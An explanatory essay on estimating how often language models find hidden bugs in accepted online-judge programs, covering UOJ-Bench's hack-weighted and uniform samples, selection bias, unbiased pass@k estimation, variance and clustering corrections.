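# Pass@k and selection bias in estimating how often language models find zero-day bugs

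## Hidden bugs in accepted programs, and what a discovery rate measures

A language model can read a program that has passed every known test and search for an input that makes it fail. The model's zero-day discovery rate is the share of examined programs for which it finds such an input. A "zero-day" bug here is one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had found before. Researchers use these rates to gauge how much language models add to ordinary software testing.

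*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported two discovery rates for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 5.32% and 4.12%. The model had ten attempts at each program in both cases, and only the choice of programs differed. The higher rate comes from a sample weighted towards programming problems where people had already found many bugs, and the lower one from a sample that gave every program the same chance of selection. Both rates are correct, but quoting either as "how often the model finds new bugs" is incomplete without saying how the programs were sampled.

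The programs in both samples come from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese competitive-programming site. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, UOJ-Bench, from it.

### What "accepted" means on an online judge

An online judge is a website that marks programs automatically. Each problem statement specifies the input format, the maximum input size, the required output, and the time and memory limits. The judge compiles the source code a user uploads, runs it on hidden tests and returns a verdict such as Accepted, Wrong Answer or Time Limit Exceeded. An accepted submission, also called a full-score submission on UOJ, has passed every test the judge has for that problem.

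Passing a judge's tests is good evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. If a problem allows any list of 100,000 integers between one and a billion, there are $10^{900000}$ legal inputs, and the judge might try a few dozen of them.

Xu and colleagues mention a typical mistake, the expression `(a-b)%m`. The programmer wants the remainder of a − b after division by m, as a number from 0 to m − 1. In C++, the language of nearly all these submissions, the remainder of a negative number is zero or negative. With a = 2, b = 5 and m = 7, the program computes −3 instead of 4. The program is still accepted if a is at least as large as b in every test.

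Programming contests sometimes accept wrong programs. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, cite a 2023 audit in which Liu and colleagues ran random tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and found faulty solutions for 43.1% of the problems. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI coding agents write new tests for 106 AtCoder problems. With one of those agents, they confirmed bugs in 589 of 20,375 accepted submissions, or 2.9%. The share of problems, which is the figure comparable to Liu and colleagues' 43.1%, was much higher: the newer audit found at least one faulty submission for 74 of the 106 problems, about 70%.

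(The literature has no settled name for these programs. Hort and Moonen call them false negatives, because the tests failed to detect a fault, while Xu and colleagues call the misleading Accepted verdicts false positives.)

### Covert errors and the contest sense of "zero-day"

Xu and colleagues call an error overt if it makes a program fail at least one standard test, and covert if the program passes all of them but fails on some other legal input. UOJ-Bench contains 479 submissions with overt errors and 1,046 with covert errors that UOJ's users later exposed. With one attempt per program, GPT-OSS-120B found a failing input for 31.11% of the programs with overt errors and 20.17% of those with covert errors.

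Some covert errors are much subtler than a missing `+m`. One accepted program, which works modulo 998,244,353, merges edges of a graph and later divides by a number it has accumulated along the way. It fails only if that number is zero, which requires an input designed around the program's merging scheme. A human had found such an input, but Google's Gemini-3-pro-preview did not find one in 100 attempts.

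All of those 1,525 programs are faulty, and someone has already found an input that makes each one fail. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system could therefore label every program wrong and score perfectly on that judgement without finding a single failing input. A success rate on this set measures how often a model exposes an error that is known to exist. It can't be used to estimate how many accepted programs have errors.

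For that reason, Xu and colleagues also had the models look for bugs in accepted submissions that nobody had broken. They first re-ran each sampled submission against UOJ's current tests and kept only those that still got a full score. In this setting, a zero-day bug is a hidden error with no known failing test.

The term "zero-day" comes from computer security, where it means a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. An attacker might use one to steal data or take over a machine. A contest zero-day is new in the same sense, but it makes a practice program print the wrong number and need not be dangerous to anyone. It is also far easier to confirm, because a contest problem comes with an exact statement of the task and a program that produces the right answer, and most real software has neither.

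### How UOJ confirms a hack

A hack is a valid input on which an accepted submission fails. UOJ allows its users to hack one another's programs, and it handles each try in the same way:

1. A user chooses an accepted submission and supplies an input that should break it.
2. An input validator checks that the input obeys the problem statement. Eolymp's *Validators*, a help page from another online judge, describes such a program as one that tests an input against the stated constraints and grades nothing. The step is no formality. On Codeforces, a large contest site with its own hacking system, 15.4% of about a million hacking attempts had invalid inputs, according to Hort and Moonen.
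3. The reference solution, a program that the problem's setters trust, runs on the input and produces the expected output.
4. The target submission runs on the same input, and UOJ compares the two outputs. Where a problem has several right answers, a separate checker program decides whether the target's output is one of them. The hack succeeds if the target gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds its time or memory limit.
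5. UOJ adds the successful input to the problem's Extra Tests, which supplement the original ones.
6. UOJ re-judges all full-score submissions to the problem. Any other program that fails on the new input loses its full score too.

Because of the last two steps, a program's "accepted" status can change over time. Each hack makes the tests stricter and removes some faulty programs from the accepted set, so a discovery rate measured this year applies to the programs that passed this year's tests.

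Xu and colleagues gave the model the problem statement and the source code of one submission, and asked for a short Python program that prints a failing input. They sent that program to UOJ, which ran the same checks described above. The model did not have to explain the bug or supply the right answer. If it described a real error correctly but produced an input that the submission handled correctly, the attempt counted as a failure. So if the checks work, false alarms cannot inflate the discovery rate.

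The checks depend on the reference solution, which can also be wrong. Qingyu's *GPT 話你知* lists problems on the judge QOJ for which language models found faster solutions than the problem setters had, and marks some where the models also found errors in the setter's own program.

The re-judging step protects UOJ against this. If the reference solution breaks on the new input, most accepted submissions typically fail too, and UOJ flags the case for its administrators to examine by hand. If the reference solution passes and only a few submissions fail, including the target, UOJ automatically accepts the bug as real. CSES, a Finnish collection of programming problems, is more cautious and has an administrator look at each hacking input before adding it to the test data.

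Xu and colleagues write that their procedure guarantees genuine errors, which seems slightly too strong. Suppose the reference solution and nearly all accepted submissions share a mistake, and the target is one of the few programs that handle the input correctly. The target's output then differs from the expected output, few other submissions fail, and UOJ records a hack against a correct program. This is probably rare, but the procedure as they describe it would not catch it.

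The opposite error, missing a real bug, is certain to be common. Deng and colleagues, who trained a model to search for failing inputs, designed their scoring around the fact that a single legal input that breaks a program proves it has a bug, but a failed search doesn't prove it correct. In the sample in which every program was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-OSS-120B failed to break 95.88% of the programs in ten attempts. An unknown share of those programs also contain bugs. If the confirmations are sound, the discovery rate is a lower bound on the share of examined programs that contain a bug, and how far the true share exceeds it depends on how good the model is at finding bugs.

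### Populations, samples and selection bias

The difference between 5.32% and 4.12% is an instance of an old problem in statistics, and a library shows it with easier numbers.

A library has 200 children's books and 800 adult books. Forty books in each group are missing pages, so 80 of the 1,000 books, or 8%, are damaged. A librarian who doesn't know this pulls 100 books at random from each group and finds, on average, 20 damaged children's books and 5 damaged adult books. In her sample, 25 of 200 books, or 12.5%, are damaged.

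The 1,000 books are her target population, the full set she wants her figure to describe. The 200 she pulled are her sample. A book's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample, which was 1 in 2 for a children's book and 1 in 8 for an adult one. Selection bias is the error that arises when the sampling method favours items with higher or lower values of what she is measuring. Here it adds 4.5 percentage points to her figure.

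A bigger sample does not remove the bias. If she pulls 200 books from each room, she expects 40 and 10 damaged ones, or 50 in 400, which is 12.5% again. The bias appears because the books she was more likely to pick were also more likely to have pages missing. If children and adults had been equally rough with their books, her sample would have given the right answer on average, even with uneven inclusion probabilities.

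On UOJ, the target population might be all accepted submissions. In the sample behind the 5.32%, a submission's probability of inclusion depended on how many successful hacks its problem had already received. Past hacks plausibly indicate weak tests, which let more errors through. Xu and colleagues skewed the sample on purpose, because zero-day bugs are rare and they wanted to find more with the same number of model calls. This is a sensible way to find bugs, and 5.32% is correct for the programs they examined, but using it as an estimate for all of UOJ would introduce selection bias.

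### Three choices behind every discovery rate

Anyone who reports a discovery rate has decided which programs to examine, how many attempts to allow, and what to count as a confirmed bug. Each decision can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

How the programs were chosen is often less obvious than it was at UOJ. Xie and colleagues took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions for each AtCoder problem, or all of them if there were fewer. A problem with thousands of accepted submissions therefore counts for no more than a problem with 200, and the sample covers 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to those problems. They also left out problems with several right answers, which UOJ-Bench keeps. Their 2.9% describes that sample, so the fact that it is lower than UOJ's 4.12% does not show that AtCoder has better tests.

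The number of attempts matters at least as much. An attempt is one independent answer from the model for one submission, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On UOJ-Bench's known covert errors, Gemini-3-pro-preview succeeded 44.17% of the time with one attempt. When Xu and colleagues sampled it repeatedly on 100 of those programs, it broke 93. A rate reported without k is therefore hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues also write that GPT-OSS-120B uncovers errors in over 10% of the accepted submissions in their tilted sample, about twice the 5.32%, but that sentence doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader cannot tell whether more attempts account for the gap.

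The AtCoder audit has no k to compare, because each agent wrote only one set of tests per problem, without seeing the submissions. Xie and colleagues capped each set at 50 inputs and ran it against every sampled submission. Five agents individually produced between 514 and 597 confirmed finds, and together they produced 906 after duplicates were removed, so adding agents raises the total much as adding attempts does.

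The same audit shows how much the discovery rate depends on the rule for confirming a bug. One agent's tests gave 729 reproducible failures. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of them, 123 from a single problem, because a larger pool of accepted programs agreed with the supposedly faulty submission rather than the expected output. Another 15 were harmless differences in decimal rounding, which left the 589. Had the raw failures counted, the rate would have been 3.6% instead of 2.9%. Across all five agents, the check on legal inputs had a larger effect, removing 1,094 submissions for which every failing input broke the problem's rules. After that check and the rounding check, 906 submissions remained.

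Whether a slow program counts as buggy depends on the definition used. UOJ counts a submission as hacked if it runs past the time limit. Xie and colleagues exclude time-limit failures from all their bug claims, on the grounds that whether a slow solution is wrong depends on what the problem's setter intended. A program that always prints the right answer but takes too long on one unusual input can therefore count as having a zero-day bug in UOJ-Bench but no bug in the AtCoder audit.

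## How pass@k turns repeated attempts into a success rate

A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a model that fails to break a program at first may break it on the fourth try. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same calculation applies to bug finding, although the paper tested code writing. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

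### From one submission to many

Suppose each attempt at a submission succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.3, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time. If the checks on each hack are sound, p is zero for a correct submission, so more attempts never produce a success.

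For M submissions with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, pass@k is the average

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The $p_i$ can differ widely. Chen and colleagues show three problems that one version of Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@k averaged over those three is 36% at one attempt, 63% at ten and 80% at a hundred. Most of the growth from ten to a hundred comes from the hardest problem.

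The formula applies only to independent attempts made under the same settings. It doesn't apply if an agent reads its earlier failures before trying again, because p then changes between attempts. The settings also affect p. For example, temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. Chen and colleagues found that, for one small model, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. More varied answers are worse on average, but a large batch of them is more likely to contain one that works.

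The ranking of two models can depend on k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. The training raised the one-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business settings. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty the two versions were nearly indistinguishable.

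### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

In practice p is unknown. An evaluator makes n attempts at a submission, where n is at least k, and counts c successes. Chen and colleagues' estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed, which is zero if fewer than k attempts failed. The formula therefore gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

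This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Any k of the n attempts, chosen without looking at the results, are independent, so they include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k that include a success, so its expected value is this same probability. The groups overlap, which makes their results correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average.

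A small case confirms it. With n = 3 and k = 2, the formula gives 0 for no successes, 2/3 for one success, and 1 for two or three. Weighting each value by its probability gives

$$3p(1-p)^2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 2p-p^2 = 1-(1-p)^2.$$

(Computing the formula directly is awkward, because $\binom{200}{100}$ is about $9\times10^{58}$. Chen and colleagues' code multiplies c small factors instead, using the equivalent form $1-\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}(1-k/i)$.)

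With fewer than k attempts, no unbiased estimate exists. Any estimate based on n attempts assigns some number g(c) to each possible count of successes, so its expected value is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n} g(c)\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}.$$

The expected value of any estimator based on n independent attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree k. If k is larger than n, the two cannot be equal for every p, so no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists. Walder and Karkhanis trace this result to a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950.

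One attempt per submission doesn't provide enough information to estimate pass@2, so a better formula would not help. Suppose a model breaks half of a large set of submissions with one attempt each. If every submission has a 50% chance of being broken on each attempt, pass@2 is 75%. If the model always breaks half of the submissions and never breaks the rest, pass@2 is 50%. Both cases produce the same data when each submission gets only one attempt.

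### Two shortcuts that err in opposite directions

Chen and colleagues warn that estimating p by c/n and putting that into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased "plug-in" estimate. If one of 20 attempts succeeds and k = 10, a random group of 10 attempts includes the successful one half the time, so the unbiased estimate is 50%. The plug-in estimate is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing ten attempts from the twenty with replacement. Some draws can repeat an earlier attempt, so the ten draws cover fewer than ten different attempts on average and are more likely to miss the success.

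None of this makes 50% the better answer in every single case. If the true p happens to be 0.05, the true pass@10 is 40.1%, and the plug-in estimate is exactly right when c = 1. The bias appears in the average over all the counts that could have come up:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Probability if p = 0.05 | Unbiased pass@10 | Plug-in pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
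| 2 | 18.9% | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 89.5% | 80.3% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | over 95% | over 89% |
| Average | | 40.1% | 33.6% |

The other shortcut is to pool the attempts at all submissions into a single success rate. Suppose 5% of submissions have p = 0.3 and the rest have p = 0. The true pass@10 is $0.05\times(1-0.7^{10})$, or 4.9%. The pooled success rate is 1.5%, which gives a pass@10 of $1-0.985^{10}$, or 14%. This is too high, because the model can break at most 5% of these submissions.

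The error can be just as obvious with real data. Gemini-3-pro-preview had a 44.17% success rate per attempt on UOJ-Bench's known covert errors. From that rate, the pooled formula predicts 99.7% success within ten attempts, yet repeated sampling failed to break seven of 100 such programs.

Both errors arise because $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in p for k above 1, rising steeply and then flattening. By Jensen's inequality, the average of its values at several different p is lower than its value at the average p. Pooling therefore gives too high a result, because it uses the value at the average p instead of averaging the values for the different submissions. The plug-in estimate uses the observed rate c/n, which varies around the true p, so on average it falls below the correct value at p.

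Making more attempts reduces only the plug-in bias, which shrinks as n grows because c/n approaches p. Pooling still gives 14% in the example, however many attempts the evaluator makes. To avoid both errors, the evaluator can apply the unbiased formula to each submission separately and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* does for its 2026 benchmark curves.

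### How much chance remains in the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one experiment. If n equals k, the estimate for a submission is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, and the average over submissions is the share that the model broke. UOJ-Bench's 5.32% and 4.12% are unbiased rates of this kind, but a program that the model broke once in ten attempts counts as much toward them as one that it broke every time.

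Two 2026 papers give the exact variance for a single submission: Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, and Milletarì and Kundu. Writing h(c) for the unbiased estimate after c successes, it is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n}h(c)^2\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}-\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^2.$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. For p = 0.05 and k = 10, the standard error is 49 percentage points with 10 attempts and 32 with 20. Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance is approximately $k^2p(1-p)^{2k-1}/n$ for large n, so the standard error with 100 attempts is about 14 points.

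Averaging over many submissions reduces this noise, but it also brings in another source of error, because a different random selection of submissions would have given a different result. Extra attempts do nothing about that. For M submissions drawn independently from a large population,

$$\text{variance of the average}=\frac{\text{variance of true pass@}k\text{ between submissions}+\text{average variance from attempts}}{M}.$$

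Extra attempts per submission reduce the standard error more when many submissions each have a small chance of success than when a few have a large one. In the example where 5% of submissions have p = 0.3, a sample of 1,000 submissions with ten attempts each has a standard error of 0.68 percentage points. Infinitely many attempts would reduce it only to 0.67. If instead half of all submissions have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0, pass@10 is almost the same, at 4.8%. The standard error with ten attempts is also similar, at 0.67 points, but infinitely many attempts would reduce it to 0.15. An evaluator who recorded only whether each program broke within ten attempts couldn't tell which situation applied.

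Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent understates the standard error of the success rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and estimated the one-attempt success rate. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as independent and 7.3 when they grouped them by task. Li and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its results, when they compute confidence intervals for pass@1.

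In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend making between 2k and 4k attempts per problem. They calculated the largest 95% margin of error that randomness in the attempts alone could cause. For 164 problems, it is 5.0 points with 32 attempts and k = 16, and 3.4 points with 128 attempts and k = 32. With only k attempts, it is 7.7 points. This recommendation is sensible for a fixed benchmark, where nobody wants to generalise to other problems. When the goal is to estimate a discovery rate for a whole site and most programs never break, it is often better to spend the same money on testing more programs.

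Computing errors one submission at a time can be misleading when c is zero. Putting c/n into the exact variance formula then gives a standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't show that p is zero. Ten failures in a row still happen about 5% of the time when p is 0.26. In a search for zero-day bugs, c is zero for nearly every program. Computing the error from the spread of the estimates across independently drawn submissions avoids the problem and automatically includes the noise from attempts.

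### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator can save money by moving on to the next program as soon as one attempt succeeds. Stopping early doesn't change pass@k, provided that the evaluator makes up to k attempts at every program and scores each program as broken or not, because the skipped attempts couldn't change a program's score. If the evaluator also records which attempt succeeded, pass@j for any smaller j is the share of programs broken within the first j attempts.

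Putting the shortened counts into Chen and colleagues' formula biases the estimate. The formula is meant for an n fixed in advance, but here n depends on the results. If the first success comes on attempt 3, then c = 1 and n = 3, and the formula gives a pass@1 of 1/3. For a submission with p = 0.3 and a limit of ten attempts, such estimates average 51% rather than 30%, because the first success is most likely to come early, when 1/n is largest.

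Dividing all successes by all attempts instead underestimates pass@1 when success rates differ between submissions. In the population where 5% of submissions have p = 0.3, the ratio is about 0.5%, while the true pass@1 is 1.5%. The ratio is too low because attempts stop after a success, so programs the model can break tend to get fewer attempts, while the others get all ten.

Scoring each program by whether it broke by attempt j gives the only estimate from such data that is unbiased for every p. A first success on attempt 1, 2, …, k has probability $p$, $p(1-p)$, …, $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, and no success has probability $(1-p)^k$. These polynomials are linearly independent, so only one set of scores can have the right average for all p. An evaluator who stops at the first success therefore gives up the gain from averaging over many groups of attempts.

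The saving can also be small. A program with p = 0.3 needs 3.2 attempts on average instead of ten, but the 95% that never break need all ten. Overall, the evaluator averages 9.66 attempts per program, a saving of 3.4%.

### Predicting many attempts from few

Sixty attempts per program may cost too much. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate pass@60 from as few as five attempts. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because they add an assumption about how p varies across tasks.

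They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, or a mixture of up to four such curves. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most likely, and they use a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide how many curves to include. Pass@k then follows directly. For a single curve it is

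$$\text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

If α = β = 1, every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the formula gives k/(k + 1), which is 50% at one attempt and 91% at ten. Pooling would give 99.9% at ten.

Tironi and colleagues tested the method on existing results for 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with 80 attempts per question. They hid most of the attempts, estimated pass@60 from the rest, and compared the answer with the unbiased estimate from all 80. The average errors, in percentage points, include these:

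| Attempts used per question | Competition maths, plug-in | Competition maths, Beta | Graduate-level questions, plug-in | Graduate-level questions, Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.29 | 4.57 | 17.93 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 4.46 | 2.96 | 6.64 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 2.12 | 3.45 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 2.32 | 0.20 |

The competition benchmarks have 30 questions each and the graduate-level set has 3,600, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy, though the models and the difficulty also differ. With 60 attempts, the unbiased formula can be used, and its errors of 1.16 and 0.09 points are smaller than either alternative's. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased formula when k is no larger than the number of attempts, and the Beta method when k is larger.

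Their method also gives confidence intervals without further model calls. On one 30-question competition with five attempts per question, the 95% intervals for pass@60 contained the 80-attempt figure for all 20 models. The intervals were 25 points wide on average, so this was not a very demanding test.

Bug finding is a harder case for this method than exam questions. Most accepted programs may be correct, with p exactly zero, but a Beta curve assigns no program a p of exactly zero. The estimated pass@k therefore approaches 100% as k grows, even though the true figure can't exceed the share of programs with bugs. For the earlier population, where 5% of submissions have p = 0.3, a single Beta curve chosen to match pass@1 and pass@2 estimates pass@10 at 6.4% and pass@1000 at about 20%. The true figures are 4.9% and 5%.

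A second curve concentrated near zero could represent the correct programs. But the selection criterion selected a single curve in 95% of Tironi and colleagues' fits, and five attempts per task can determine the parameters of at most two curves. Researchers should check this method on programs with many recorded attempts before using it to extrapolate a zero-day rate.

### Distinct bugs and the cost of checking

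Pass@k counts a program as broken whether the model finds one of its bugs ten times or ten different bugs once each. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, count distinct results instead. In their bug-finding test, a model reads one of 188 programming problems and proposes up to five test inputs per attempt. They ran these inputs on programs already known to be wrong, which they had sorted into 6,422 bug classes by which existing tests each program failed. The score after k attempts is the share of a problem's bug classes that the inputs have exposed.

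If every success counts as the same result, this measure reduces to pass@k. Otherwise it can rank models differently from pass@k. Le Bronnec and Yokota compared 24 combinations of model and settings on five kinds of task. On every kind except bug finding, the combination that led after one attempt no longer led at the full number of attempts.

The same idea gives a per-bug version of pass@k. For B known bugs, let $c_b$ be the number of attempts, out of n, that exposed bug b. Then

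$$\text{per-bug pass@}k=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_b}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Suppose one program has one bug and another has four, and a model always finds the first program's bug and one of the second program's four. Its success rate is 100% per program but 40% per bug. Calculating the per-bug rate requires a list of all the bugs, which isn't available in a search for zero-days. An evaluator can count the distinct bugs found in such a search but can't say what share of the total they are. Even counting them requires a rule for deciding when two failing inputs expose the same bug, and a successful hack on UOJ shows only that the program fails, not which bug made it fail.

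Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used the per-bug version to measure how well models find errors in scientific papers. They collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted, and ran each model eight times on every paper. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4% of the errors with one run and 37.8% with four. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Son and colleagues count every other claim as false, which could understate the model's precision, although their case studies suggest that few of those claims were real errors. Four runs roughly double the share of errors found but produce about four times as many claims to check.

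Pass@k does not account for that work. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Their fine-tuned Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to choose from 100 samples per problem, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. For hacks, UOJ's judge serves as the oracle.

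Even if checking takes no effort, a higher pass@k can mean more attempts per bug. In the population where 5% of submissions have p = 0.3, one attempt at each of 1,000 programs breaks 15 on average, or one for every 67 attempts. Allowing up to ten attempts at each program and stopping at the first success breaks about 49, or one for roughly every 200 attempts.

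## Hack-weighted against uniform sampling in UOJ-Bench

GPT-OSS-120B had ten attempts at every program in both zero-day samples, so the gap between 5.32% and 4.12% must come from the choice of programs or from chance.

### Five programs for every known hack

Xu and colleagues built the hack-weighted sample, Zero-Day-Hacking-5K, from UOJ-Bench's 1,046 known covert errors, each of which a UOJ user had exposed with a hack. For every hack, they drew five accepted submissions to the same problem from the site's history. Each problem has at most ten of these hacks, so the number of programs drawn ranged from five for a problem with one hack to 50 for a problem with ten. They then re-judged the programs and removed any that no longer got a full score.

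Five programs per hack would make 5,230, but the sample has 5,060. Xu and colleagues don't explain why 170 are missing. Some probably failed the current tests. Others may never have existed, because a very hard problem with four hacks needs 20 accepted submissions and may not have that many.

If problem j has $h_j$ hacks in the set and $N_j$ accepted submissions, each submission's inclusion probability is about $5h_j/N_j$, so it depends on the number of hacks per accepted submission. For a problem with ten hacks, each submission has a 1 in 2 chance of selection if there are 100 accepted submissions and a 1 in 40 chance if there are 2,000.

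Xu and colleagues used hack-weighted sampling to find more bugs with the same number of model calls, which also separates strong models from weak ones more clearly. They say it also helps skip "low-signal" problems, such as pure combinatorics. They may have been thinking that the input to such a problem is often just one or two numbers, so a few tests can cover most of the ways a program could go wrong.

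A problem with no hack in the set has an inclusion probability of zero, even if users have successfully hacked it. UOJ's database holds 2,193 successful hacks by users, and fewer than half of them are in the set. Xu and colleagues left out problems that need several files, problems that depend heavily on randomised algorithms, hacks that users made on their own code, and slow programs that UOJ's newer hardware now runs in time. A lack of hacks also does not prove that a problem's tests are strong, since few people may have tried to hack it.

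The sample also leans heavily towards difficult problems. Xu and colleagues sort problems into four levels, from Easy, comparable to the first problem of a beginners' contest on Codeforces, to Ultrahard, comparable to the last problem of the International Olympiad in Informatics. The success rates they report at each level imply that 33 of the 1,046 hacks are on Easy problems, 196 on Medium, 378 on Hard and 439 on Ultrahard. Drawing five programs per hack keeps those proportions, so about 78% of the hack-weighted sample comes from Hard and Ultrahard problems, though the 170 missing programs could shift that figure.

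### 269 broken programs against 200

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues check the effect of the hack-weighting by running GPT-OSS-120B on 4,854 accepted submissions drawn uniformly at random, again with ten attempts each.

| | Hack-weighted | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 5,060 | 4,854 |
| Programs broken within ten attempts | 269 | 200 |
| Discovery rate | 5.32% | 4.12% |
| 95% interval, treating programs as independent | 4.7% to 5.9% | 3.6% to 4.7% |
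| Programs examined per find | 18.8 | 24.3 |

The gap is 1.2 percentage points. To see whether chance could produce it, suppose that both samples had the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 469 finds in 9,914 programs, or 4.73%. The gap divided by its standard error is then

$$z=\frac{0.0532-0.0412}{\sqrt{0.0473\times0.9527\times\left(\frac{1}{5060}+\frac{1}{4854}\right)}}\approx 2.8.$$

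If the programs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 0.5% of the time. The ratio of the two rates is 1.29, with a 95% interval of about 1.08 to 1.54. Hack-weighted sampling therefore probably raised the discovery rate, but the data fit a 10% increase about as well as a 50% increase.

Hack-weighting reduced the number of programs needed by only 22%, since finding 269 broken programs in a uniform sample would take about 6,530 programs instead of 5,060. At the token counts and prices that Xu and colleagues give for known covert errors, one attempt by GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.0006, so the whole hack-weighted run would have cost about $32 and saved about $9. Hack-weighting makes more sense for expensive models. For Gemini-3-pro-preview, ten attempts at every program would cost about $13,000, and the saving would be nearly $4,000 if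 the ratio of sample sizes is the same for that model.

### Clustering within problems

The calculation of z treats the 5,060 programs as independent, but programs written for the same problem share a statement, tests and often a standard algorithm. If the tests never check for an overflow, ten different programs may all have that bug, and the model may break all ten in the same way. Those ten finds provide less evidence about the effect of the tilt than ten finds on ten different problems.

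Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Leslie Kish's 1965 approximation for groups of equal size:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

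Here m is the number of programs per problem, and ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between problems. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so z shrinks by the same factor. At a design effect of $(2.80/1.96)^2$, or about 2.05, z falls to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The gap would therefore not be significant if both samples had a design effect above that. If only the hack-weighted sample had a design effect above 1, that design effect would have to reach about 2.9 for the same result.

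Even weak correlation can produce design effects of this size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out two cases for test prompts written from shared templates, both with ρ = 0.1. Groups of 10 give a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 give 3.4. Applying these to both UOJ samples would reduce z to 2.0 and 1.5.

The true ρ for UOJ depends on how much the break rate varies between problems. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of the programs belong to problems where the model breaks 20% of programs, and the rest belong to problems where it breaks 1.6%. The overall rate is then about 5.3%, ρ is about 0.11, and the design effect with 25 programs per problem is 3.6. Xu and colleagues also report large differences between problems, with a break rate above 5% on only around 30 of them. A design effect above 2 seems more likely than not.

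Whether to apply a clustering correction depends on the question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the need for the correction depends on how researchers drew the sample, not only on whether results within a group are correlated. For the hack-weighted sample, Xu and colleagues took a fixed quota from every problem with a hack in the set rather than picking problems at random. If the aim is to describe UOJ's existing programs, differences between problems therefore add no sampling error to that sample's discovery rate, and the standard error is slightly smaller than the formula for independent observations gives. That formula is right for the uniform sample, provided it was a simple random draw from the whole site. The z of 2.8 can therefore stand for the claim that the tilt toward hacks raised the discovery rate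 on UOJ itself.

A broader claim is that past hacks point to undiscovered bugs on new problems or on another judge. The problems are the units of evidence for that claim, so the correction applies. The evidence for the broader claim is weak, but most people who cite the comparison will probably want to make it.

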